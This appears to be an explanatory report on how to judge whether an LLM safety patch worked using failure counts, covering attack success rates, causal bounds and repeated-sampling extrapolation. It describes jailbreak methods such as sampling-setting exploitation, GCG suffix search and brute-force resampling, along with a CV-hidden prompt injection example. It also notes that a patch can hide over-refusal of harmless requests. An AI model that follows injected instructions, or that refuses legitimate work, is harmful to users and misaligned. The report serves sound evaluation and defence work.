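# How to Tell Whether a Safety Patch Worked When Failures Can Be Counted but Not Traced to a Cause

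## The problem: failures that can be counted but not traced

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, using billions of numerical weights learned in training. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and avoid certain actions, but the training is imperfect. In this report, a failure is an output or action that breaks a stated safety rule. A safety patch is any change a developer makes to try to reduce failures found in testing or live use. It may be retraining, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), a filter on inputs or outputs, or an adjustment to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer).

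The developer then has to judge whether the patch worked. Usually the only evidence is the number of failed attempts before and after it.

### Attacks and success rates

Many of these counts come from red-teaming, deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. Testers often look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the usual procedure. Testers start with a set of harmful requests, transform each one with an attack method, send the result to the model and collect the response. A judge, who may be a person but is often another program, decides whether the response counts as a failure.

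The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, judged successful. The two shares can differ when testers may try the same goal repeatedly, so a report should state which one it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a fall in ASR often cannot support the claim that a patch made a system safer, although developers routinely cite it as proof.

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 test prompts to a model, once each, and the judge marks 80 responses as failures. The developer installs a patch and sends the same prompts again, and the judge marks 50 responses as failures. The per-attempt ASR has fallen from 8% to 5%. The developer cannot conclude from these two totals that the patch fixed 30 failures, but with a language model there is often little other evidence.

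### How ordinary bugs get fixed

A programmer who receives a bug report can often repeat the steps that crashed the program, trace the crash to a faulty line, change that line, and repeat the steps to check the fix. Many security flaws can be traced and fixed this way. *VulnRepairEval* (2025), a test of how well AI models repair vulnerable software, classes some flaws as easy, and these are typically in a single function. The programmer can then test the repair by rerunning the exploit that demonstrated the flaw.

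Some fixes remove a whole class of flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep user data separate from commands so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, to turn the agent against its user's intent. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. A language model has no separate channels for commands and data, and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to follow its proper instructions over others, mark outside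 content as data or try to detect attacks, but he expects these measures to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, not eliminate it. The effect of such a patch therefore has to be estimated from samples.

Even in ordinary software, it can be hard to tell whether a patch removed the root cause of a failure. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), which presents an AI agent for fixing security flaws, reports that evaluators lack a reliable ground truth for this. Rerunning the exploit can also mislead. *PatchBench* (2026) documents patches that stop the known exploit but leave malformed behaviour in place or change how the program treats legitimate input.

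Ordinary software can also fail at random. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, by Lam, Muşlu and colleagues, examined such tests in six Microsoft projects. In several cases, developers had lengthened a waiting time in the test, stopped seeing the failure and declared the problem fixed. When the researchers measured how often those tests failed, the change had made no difference. Microsoft's engineers could at least try to eliminate flaky tests, whereas this sort of variation is part of a language model's normal operation.

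### Why a model's failures are harder to trace

At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on Monday and a harmful answer on Tuesday, even though the model has not changed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services return differing outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. A large part of the cause is that servers process many users' requests in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can alter the order of the arithmetic, which can change the rounding.

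Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model, but throughput fell by roughly 61.5%. Exact repetition lets engineers retest one prompt properly, but it does not locate the cause of the failure or show how the model behaves at the settings customers use.

Even a failure that recurs every time can rarely be traced to a faulty line of code, because no line contains the rule that the model broke. Refusals result from the combined effect of a great many weights, which also serve the model's other abilities. A developer might therefore intervene in many different places. *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 resolved issues from four open-source machine-learning projects. Of the 64 issues that concerned AI components,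 28 required changes outside the production code, for instance to prompts, data or configuration. In one issue from TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, developers struggled to tell whether a patch had improved a model's accuracy, because repeated attempts to reproduce the problem gave inconsistent results. Only four of the 100 issues raised that difficulty, but most of the sample came from tools for building models, and randomness has far more scope to affect a deployed chatbot.

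Deployed systems also have several defences at once. The model may have learned to refuse a request, the system prompt may forbid it, and separate filters may screen both the request and the answer. If no harmful output appears, any one or more of these may have been responsible.

In January 2026, after the social media company X had announced curbs on sexualised images from its chatbot Grok, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in the middle of the month and 29 of 43 (67%) near its end, according to the Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. Reuters could not determine whether the drop was due to a change in the model, a change in company policy or chance, and neither X nor Grok's developer xAI answered questions about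 it. The reporters could not always explain individual refusals either. Sometimes Grok did not reply, gave a generic error message or returned a picture of somebody else. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

### Three unknowns

Behind the fall from 80 failures to 50 lie three separate things that the developer does not know.

One unknown is which weakness caused each failure. All 80 might come from a single gap, such as a readiness to answer harmful questions inside a work of fiction, or from dozens of unrelated gaps. Two patches could leave the same number of failures in the test but differ in how well they stop new attacks. A patch that closes a common gap should also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, whereas a patch that teaches the model to recognise 30 particular prompts will do little against the next 30.

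Failure counts also don't show which fix prevented a failure. Developers in a hurry tend to ship several changes together, such as a retrained model and a new filter. If a prompt that used to fail now passes, either change might have been enough by itself, or both might have been necessary. A developer who wants to drop the filter because it slows the service down needs to know whether the retrained model is enough without it.

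It is also unclear whether a failure that disappears was fixed or just didn't recur by chance. For example, the 80 original failures might have come from 160 prompts that each fail half the time, while the other 840 prompts never fail. If we reran the test without a patch, about 40 of the original failures would disappear and about 40 prompts that had passed would fail, so the total would stay near 80. Someone who looked only at the original failures would see half of them gone and might credit some recent change.

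Real models behave somewhat like this. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once over the 20 runs. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12% of them over five runs. These figures somewhat overstate the models' instability, because the judge was itself inconsistent and a change from refusal to partial compliance counts the same as a change from refusal to full compliance. In the one model that Larsen examined by topic, the labels varied most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the right response is debatable, and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. So when a failure disappears after a patch,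 that is weaker evidence that the patch worked in some categories than in others.

### A patch that took failures from 68% to zero

Some of these difficulties remain even when a patch has a large effect. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a patch that a vendor could send to customers between major releases. The patch is 50 artificial tokens, strings of learned numbers with no equivalent in words, which the customer's system places before every input. The model's own weights don't change. For Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights, the patch adds 0.003% to that number and takes up less than five megabytes.

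The patch is a prefix, and training it requires a second, safer model. The first stage trains the prefix to make the flawed model imitate the safer model's answers. The second trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, to shift the flawed model towards the safe answer.

To test the method on harmful requests, the researchers first created a vulnerable model by fine-tuning Google's Gemma2-9B on ordinary instruction-following data to make it more compliant. They then sent it 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used another model, LlamaGuard-3, to judge the answers.

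| Version of Gemma | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable model | 68.0% | 2.25 |
| With a plain safety instruction | 40.3% | 8.67 |
| With the learned patch | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Safer guide model | 0.0% | 9.02 |

Chance cannot explain a fall from about 218 failures to none, so the patch plainly changed the model's behaviour on these requests. However, the researchers had created the weakness themselves, in a model that they then trained to refuse again, and such a weakness may be easier to repair than a flaw of unknown origin. The result also does not show how much each part of the patch contributed. Its training started from the wording of a safety instruction, and an instruction alone had already brought the rate down to 40.3%. The remaining drop of 40.3 points cannot simply be credited to the learned part, which might have achieved the whole reduction without the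 wording. LlamaGuard-3 also both selected the training pairs and judged the results, so the patch may have partly learned to produce what LlamaGuard-3 labels safe.

The perplexity column shows how unpredictable the text is to a reference model, Llama-2-7B. A value of 2.25 means that the reference model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.25 equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity as a rough check on fluency, and lower is usually better. Arif and colleagues conclude that the patch preserved fluency, because the patched model's perplexity matches that of the safer guide model. But perplexity quadrupled compared with the model that customers would have been running before. The text may have become worse or just different, since a refusal does not read like a long compliant answer. The match with the guide is also suspiciously close. In the full results,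 the two perplexities agree to four decimal places for Gemma and two other models, which would be unlikely if the patched model and the guide each sampled their own text.

Perplexity does not measure whether the patched model still helps people with harmless requests. Neither does the HarmBench score, since a model that refused everything would also score 0.0%. Arif and colleagues report no test of whether this patch causes over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. The three jailbreak methods they tried all failed against the patched model, but they leave open whether stronger attackers who adapt to it would succeed.

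Another of their experiments shows how badly a failure count can mislead when nobody looks at the outputs. On Llama-2-7B, they trained one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias. Without a patch, every one of 120 test prompts drew at least one toxic answer in 25 tries. The toxicity patch cut that share to 43%, and the bias patch cut it to zero. But the quality of the text had collapsed under the bias patch, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a real improvement. A developer who looked only at the failure count would have picked the bias patch as the better cure for toxic language.

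To avoid such mistakes, a developer must first work out what before-and-after counts can establish, then decide which failure rate matters and which test cases and attackers to measure it with. The next steps are to account for scoring errors and chance, and then to divide credit among several fixes. The last and hardest task is to estimate the failures that nobody has seen yet.

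## What before-and-after counts can establish

A developer can estimate how far a patch lowered the failure rate without tracing any failure to its cause. Medical researchers do the same in vaccine trials. Polack, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*, concluded that the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine gave 95% protection. According to *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine*, 162 people who received a placebo caught Covid-19, against 8 who received the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so vaccinated people fell ill at about 5% of the placebo group's rate. Efficacy is one minus that ratio, or about 95%. Nobody can show that the vaccine kept any particular person healthy, since most people on the placebo stayed healthy too.

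By the same formula, a patch that reduces failures from 80 to 50 per 1,000 prompts has an efficacy of 1 − 50/80, or 37.5%. Even if the judge makes no mistakes and 8% and 5% are the true failure rates, many different sets of individual changes could have produced that figure.

### Two outcomes for every case

Statisticians analyse such problems with potential outcomes. Each case has one outcome that would occur with the treatment and another that would occur without it. A patient can only ever show one of the two. For a prompt, the potential outcomes are the model's response with the patch and its response without it. If the model always answers a given prompt in the same way, every prompt belongs in one cell of this table:

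| | Passes with the patch | Fails with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the patch | Repaired | Always fails |
| Passes without the patch | Never fails | Newly failing |

Other fields use the same table with different labels. For hospital admissions after vaccination, *Vaccine Effects on In-hospital COVID-19 Outcomes* labels the four groups protected, doomed, immune and harmed. In machine learning, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a repaired case a positive flip and a new failure a negative flip.

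The 80 failures before the patch are the prompts that fail both times plus the repaired ones. The 50 failures after it are the prompts that fail both times plus the newly failing ones. Subtracting the totals cancels out the prompts that fail both times, so repaired prompts must outnumber newly failing ones by exactly 30. We can't determine the size of either group from the totals alone.

### How far the totals narrow the answer

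Write p0 for the failure rate before the patch, p1 for the rate after it, R for the share of cases repaired and N for the share newly failing. The subtraction above gives

R − N = p0 − p1.

Since N cannot be negative, R is at least p0 − p1. R cannot be negative either, which matters if the patch raised the failure rate. Every repaired case failed before the patch, so R is at most p0. Every repaired case also passes after it, so R is at most 1 − p1. Together,

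max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ R ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1),

and N is always R minus (p0 − p1). In the running example, the patch repaired between 30 and 80 cases and caused between 0 and 50 new failures. All three columns below fit the developer's totals:

| Cases per 1,000 | Fewest new failures | An intermediate possibility | Most new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Newly failing | 0 | 25 | 50 |
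| Always fails | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Never fails | 920 | 895 | 870 |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the same limits for causes and effects in general and show that they are sharp. Nobody can tighten them without more assumptions or a different kind of data, so testing more prompts would not help. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data of this kind leave the share of people harmed by a change undetermined, except in special cases. If half of a website's users click a button under the old design and half click under the new one, the redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who used to click stop and every other user start. A finer scoring scale, such as one that separates refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, does not remove the problem, because *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*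 (2026) proves that the corresponding limits are sharp for outcomes with any number of values.

If the patch lowered the failure rate and p0 and p1 add up to less than one, the gap between the limits is exactly p1, the failure rate that remains with the patch. *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality* summarises a trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in children, which had 16 cases among 747 children on a placebo and 3 among 1,514 vaccinated children, or 21.4 and 2.0 cases per 1,000. If we take these rates as exact, the vaccine protected between 19.4 and 21.4 children per 1,000 over the trial period and can have caused at most 2.0 cases per 1,000. When a patch eliminates every failure, as the learned prefix of Arif and colleagues did on their HarmBench requests, the limits meet and the patch cannot have caused new failures on the cases tested.

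A developer who knows something about each case can narrow these limits. Suppose that half of the 1,000 prompts wrap a harmful request in fiction and the other half ask directly. Failures fell from 80 to 10 among the fictional prompts and rose from 0 to 40 among the direct ones, so the overall totals are still 80 and 50. All 40 failures among the direct prompts are new, because none of those prompts failed before. Among the fictional prompts, the limits allow 70 to 80 repaired cases and 0 to 10 new failures. In total, the patch repaired 70 to 80 cases and caused 40 to 50 new failures, which is a worse result than the totals alone suggested. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, and Kallus both use recorded features of the cases to narrow the limits in this way. Categories help only if the patch's effect, or the failure rate, differs between them.

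### Credit for a single failure

The efficacy of 37.5% is the lowest possible value for the chance that the patch would have prevented a failure picked at random from the 80. The true chance could be as high as 100%. Tian and Pearl call this chance the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is the absence of the patch, and the probability is R/p0, which lies anywhere from 30/80 to 80/80.

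Courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over drugs and pollution, where a claimant must often show that an exposure more likely than not caused an illness. Tian and Pearl explain that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. The failure rate without the patch is only 1.6 times the rate with it, so the totals do not establish that the patch would probably have prevented a particular earlier failure; for that, failures would have had to fall below 40.

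A randomly chosen pass after the patch is even less likely to be due to the patch. Of the 950 prompts that pass, between 30 and 80 would have failed without it, so the chance is between 3.2% and 8.4%. These calculations also assume that the patch is the only relevant difference between the two counts. If the developer switched judges or drew the second set of prompts from a quieter week of live use, the two rates no longer describe the same cases with and without the patch.

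Epidemiologists have long used the term "attributable fraction" for several different quantities, as Greenland and Robins (1988) showed in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. In their hypothetical example, soldiers are exposed to radiation in a nuclear test and 24 of them develop leukaemia over the next 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred in that period without the radiation, which here is 6/24, or 25%. The etiologic fraction is the share of cases in which radiation played any part. If the radiation caused six cases and had nothing to do with the others, this is also 25%. If it instead brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24 and the etiologic fraction is 100%. Both explanations produce the same counts, and a larger study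 could not tell them apart. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes mistaking an excess rate for the probability of causation as a common fallacy.

Greenland and Robins note that the same ambiguity applies to prevention. If the patch caused no new failures, it prevented 30 of the original 80, or 37.5%. It may also have helped with the other 50, for example by making an attacker try 20 times instead of twice or by making the harmful answer less detailed. A count of passes and failures would not show either of these improvements.

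### Running both versions on the same prompts

Unlike a doctor, a software developer can give the same case both treatments. A developer who keeps the old version and records the result for every prompt can fill in the table directly. For example, if 45 prompts failed before and pass now, while 15 passed before and fail now, then 35 failed both times and 905 passed both times. These counts are exact, so the limits are no longer needed. The paired significance test in the section "Testing whether the difference is larger than chance" uses the two groups of prompts whose results changed.

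A new version often fails on cases the old one handled, even when it is better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models at temperature 0. In their five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 analysed problems that its predecessor had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these reversals when the overall gain was small, so a developer should look hardest for them after a modest improvement. These experiments measured correct answers, and a safety patch might behave differently. However, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar problem in security, where updates lose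 resistance to attack on inputs where the old model was robust.

### When the outputs are random

When outputs vary from run to run, running each version once cannot reliably show which cell a prompt belongs in. For the 160 prompts in the earlier example that each fail half the time, two runs of the same unpatched model would seem to show both repairs and new failures.

The solution is to replace the single outcome with a failure probability for each prompt. Let q0 be the probability that a given prompt fails without the patch and q1 the probability that it fails with it. The overall rates p0 and p1 are the averages of q0 and q1 over all prompts. A prompt improves if q1 is lower than q0 and gets worse if it is higher. The developer estimates both by running each version many times on the same prompt, much as Larsen computed a compliance rate from 20 responses per request. For the Llama model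 in that study, the label from a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Errors of nearly 10% can partly cancel in a total, but they distort a count of individual repairs far more when the whole change is three points.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran this kind of test on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each version of a model every question ten times. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but Cacioli classed 11.0% of the questions as reliably improved and 10.3% as reliably worse. A separate comparison with one run per version at temperature 0 missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged did not meet Cacioli's standard for reliable change.

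That standard was too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. It treated a shift of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but a question that both versions get right half the time would shift at least that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. The figures therefore overstate how many individual questions changed. Still, chance is unlikely to explain most of the change. Of the questions counted as changed, 71% shifted by four answers or more, and there were more improvements and more declines than Cacioli found after shuffling the version labels. For the other pair of models, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the declines did not pass that check.

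Failure probabilities can also reveal differences between patches that a single round of testing cannot show. Suppose 160 unreliable prompts each fail 50% of the time. One patch lowers that rate to 31% for every prompt, while another fixes 60 prompts completely and leaves the other 100 unchanged. Under either patch, a single run of the test should produce about 50 failures. But if an attacker can make ten independent attempts at each prompt, about 156 prompts will fail at least once under the first patch, compared with about 100 under the second.

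Vaccine researchers make the same distinction. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, calls a vaccine leaky if it reduces the risk from each exposure, and all-or-none if it protects some people completely and the rest not at all. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* reports simulations in which the two kinds of vaccine, with identical efficacy, protected a population to different degrees, because people with leaky protection risk infection each time they are exposed.

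### Assuming that the patch never causes a failure

If the patch cannot turn a pass into a failure, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity, then N is zero and R is exactly p0 − p1. The developer could then say that the patch repaired 30 cases, and the probability that it would have prevented a given earlier failure would be exactly 37.5%. *Hard, harder, hardest* considers monotonicity most plausible when a trial compares a placebo with a treatment that has few side effects, such as a vaccine, and harder to defend for toxic drugs or comparisons of two active treatments.

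Some patches come close to meeting the condition that a patch never causes a failure. A filter that can only replace an answer with a refusal will not make a chatbot's answer more harmful. It could still cause a failure in an agent, for example by stopping the agent after it has deleted a file but before it has saved the copy. Comparing a model before and after retraining is more like comparing two active treatments, because retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other requests.

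Over-broad patches break the assumption whenever the safety rules also cover behaviour that the patch damages. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) had AI agents repair security flaws in applications built on language models. Of the failed repairs, 11.3% to 24.8% stopped the unsafe behaviour in the security test but broke legitimate functions. Patches can also interfere with existing defences. A retrained model might phrase its remaining harmful answers in a way that an older filter no longer recognises, so that answers the filter used to block now get through. (The section "Dividing the credit among several fixes" deals with changes made together.)

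A vaccine can violate monotonicity. Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, protected children who had already had the disease but appeared to raise the risk for those who had not. In *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) applied the trial results to about 830,000 vaccinated children in the Philippines, assuming that 85% had been infected before. They estimated that the programme would cut severe dengue by about 70% over five years, but that the vaccine would cause 28% of the severe cases that still occurred among vaccinated children. They warned that the 28% figure could not establish what had caused an individual child's illness.

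The trials took blood before vaccination from only some participants, so the manufacturer could not properly separate those with a previous dengue infection from those without until it had a test that worked on later samples. The size of the harm remains uncertain. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of a US advisory committee, puts the risk of severe dengue at 2.44 times normal for vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 without a previous infection, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 12.56. *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines* reports a similar, inconclusive increase in this age group over longer follow-up, and a raised risk among younger children.

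A developer can look for such reversals by breaking the counts down by category. If the failure rate in any category rises by more than chance would explain, the patch caused at least some failures there. A fall in every category does not prove that the patch caused no failures, because it may have fixed more failures in each category than it caused.

### When the net change is enough

The net change in failures is enough to decide whether to ship a patch if the developer must ship it to everyone or no one, and if one failure is about as bad as another. Thirty fewer failures per 1,000 is then an improvement, whether the patch fixed 30 cases and broke none or fixed 80 and broke 50.

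If new failures may be more serious than old ones, the limits provide a simple test of whether the patch reduces total harm. Suppose each new failure does c times as much harm as a repaired one would have done. In the worst case, the patch repaired all 80 failures and caused 50 new ones, so it reduces total harm if 50 × c is less than 80, which means c must be below 1.6. In general, the threshold is p0/p1. A developer who is confident that new failures are less than 1.6 times as harmful can ship the patch without knowing how many failures it repaired and how many it caused. With the paired results above, 45 repaired and 15 new, the threshold rises to 3. But if the patch mostly stops the model from swearing and occasionally lets it give instructions for making a weapon, the new failures are far more than 3 times as harmful, and the developer has to examine them individually.

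The mix of failures also matters when different failures harm different people. A patch may lower the total number of failures and still be unacceptable if it protects English speakers but exposes Welsh speakers to new ones.

It also matters if the developer could use different versions for different cases. After the Dengvaxia findings, the World Health Organization recommended that countries considering the vaccine test children first and vaccinate only those with a previous infection. A developer could likewise apply a patch only to the categories where it helps. Choosing request by request is harder. Sheng and Lu used warning signs to pick the riskiest 10% of requests and sent those back to the old model, but no single sign worked best across all tasks and updates. Only one of the three examples they highlight produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because each request sent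 back also risked losing an answer that the new model would have got right.

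## Deciding which failure rate the patch should lower

The 8% and 5% failure rates in the running example describe 1,000 particular prompts, each sent once and marked by one judge. A developer who concludes that the patch made the model safer is making a claim about a broader failure rate, perhaps the rate on requests that attackers will send next month. That broader rate is the target quantity, or estimand, and the measured rate only estimates it. The choice of target matters because the same patch can lower one failure rate and raise another.

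### What a measured rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define the target with a threat model, a computer security term for a statement of what attackers want and can do. The threat model specifies the harmful requests of interest and how often each kind occurs. It includes a success criterion, which defines what counts as a failure. The judge only approximates this criterion (the section "Correcting for mistakes in scoring" deals with the gap). The threat model also sets the conditions, such as the model's settings and what the attacker knows about the model. When testers try the same request several times, they need a rule for combining the attempts into one verdict. Changing any of these four choices changes the target quantity, even if the model stays the same.

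The running example doesn't specify where the 1,000 prompts came from, and the meaning of the 5% failure rate depends on their source. If they are a random sample of the harmful requests in last month's traffic, 5% is an estimate of how often the patched model fails when a user asks for something harmful. If a red team wrote them to be as difficult as possible, 5% could be far above the rate in live use. Comparisons between categories also depend on how the prompts were chosen. A model that fails on 12% of fraud prompts and 3% of weapons prompts is not necessarily weaker on fraud, because the fraud prompts may be harder to refuse.

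A definition of failure can be precise and still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". They found a less obvious case in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Of the ten requests about political activities, OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The study that introduced the set had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A patch that lowered those rates might only have taught the model to refuse legitimate questions about campaigning.

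### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two target quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its target. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but the comparison no fairer.

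Running the same test before and after a patch can still give a misleading comparison. If the developers added the test prompts to the training data in between, the second run no longer measures how the new version handles unfamiliar requests. Tests can also measure the same kind of harm without being identical. A Canadian service, for example, needs different prompts in English and French.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incomparable targets comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreaks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its text, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, their own method, and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But Generation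 Exploitation had far more chances to succeed. For each request, it collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then collected a single response.

The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the share on which a single response does. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the intermediate strings it produced. Without that change, the comparison can't show which attack is better.

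Developers could easily make the same mistake with a patch. Red-teamers might have found the original failures by trying each request dozens of times, while developers test the patch by sending each request only once. The measured failure rate would probably fall even if the patch did nothing.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

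1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt at a harmful request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, this chance is 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. ASR@N is the average of this chance over all the harmful requests of interest.

ASR@N depends on how p varies between requests, so ASR@1 alone does not determine it. This is why the two patches for the 160 unreliable prompts had the same ASR after one attempt but very different ASRs after ten.

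Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered p for many requests and raised it slightly for others where it had been close to zero. The average stayed about the same, but an attacker who kept trying could succeed on more requests. The gain from changing the settings came largely from combining varied output with many tries.

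They then tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from the set described above, in their plain form, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which also counted a request as broken if any of about 50 attempts worked, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and the 83% must include some requests that were never harmful. Few chatbots let ordinary users set the temperature to 2.0. Even so, a new jailbreak tested with many attempts should have to beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design.

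Rankings of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports average success rates over six models for two attacks, DSN and Adaptive. With a single attempt, DSN was slightly ahead, at 47.3% to 46.2%, but with the maximum number of attempts, Adaptive led 59.2% to 54.8%. Adaptive gained most from the extra attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, where its rate rose from 11.9% to 44%.

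### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Sending every test request 1,000 times is expensive, especially if the developer has to repeat this for each candidate patch. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for predicting ASR@N from fewer attempts. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The distribution's average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have probabilities close to zero.

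Under this assumption, the share of requests that survive N attempts without a single success is

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N this simplifies to a scaling law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Each tenfold increase in attempts thus multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−α). With α at 0.2, 63% of the surviving requests hold out through the next tenfold increase, and with α at 0.5 only 32% do. A small α means that a large group of requests is almost impossible to break, so the success rate climbs slowly. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but their formula is clear.)

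To fit the model, a developer sends each request n times and records how many attempts succeed. It would be a mistake to treat these observed rates as the true probabilities, because a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts may still have a small chance of success. A request with a true probability of 0.05% has a 95% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but about a 39% chance of breaking within 1,000. SABER instead searches for the α and β that make the whole set of recorded counts most probable, which takes the randomness of each count into account. The version that performed best for large N then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extrapolate:

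ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from a random sample of 100 of those attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treated the observed rates as the true rates. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table.

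SABER predicted too low a rate in nine of the 12 combinations, once by six points. Underestimating the rate is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The Beta distribution also failed a goodness-of-fit test in two combinations and was marginal in a third, but SABER's predictions for those three were still better than the simpler method's.

One comparison shows how much the shape of the distribution matters. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves imply that a trained attack model called ADV-LLM succeeds on about 27% of single attempts, while random changes to a request's letters and capitals succeed on about 15%. But the random changes overtook ADV-LLM at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts they had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

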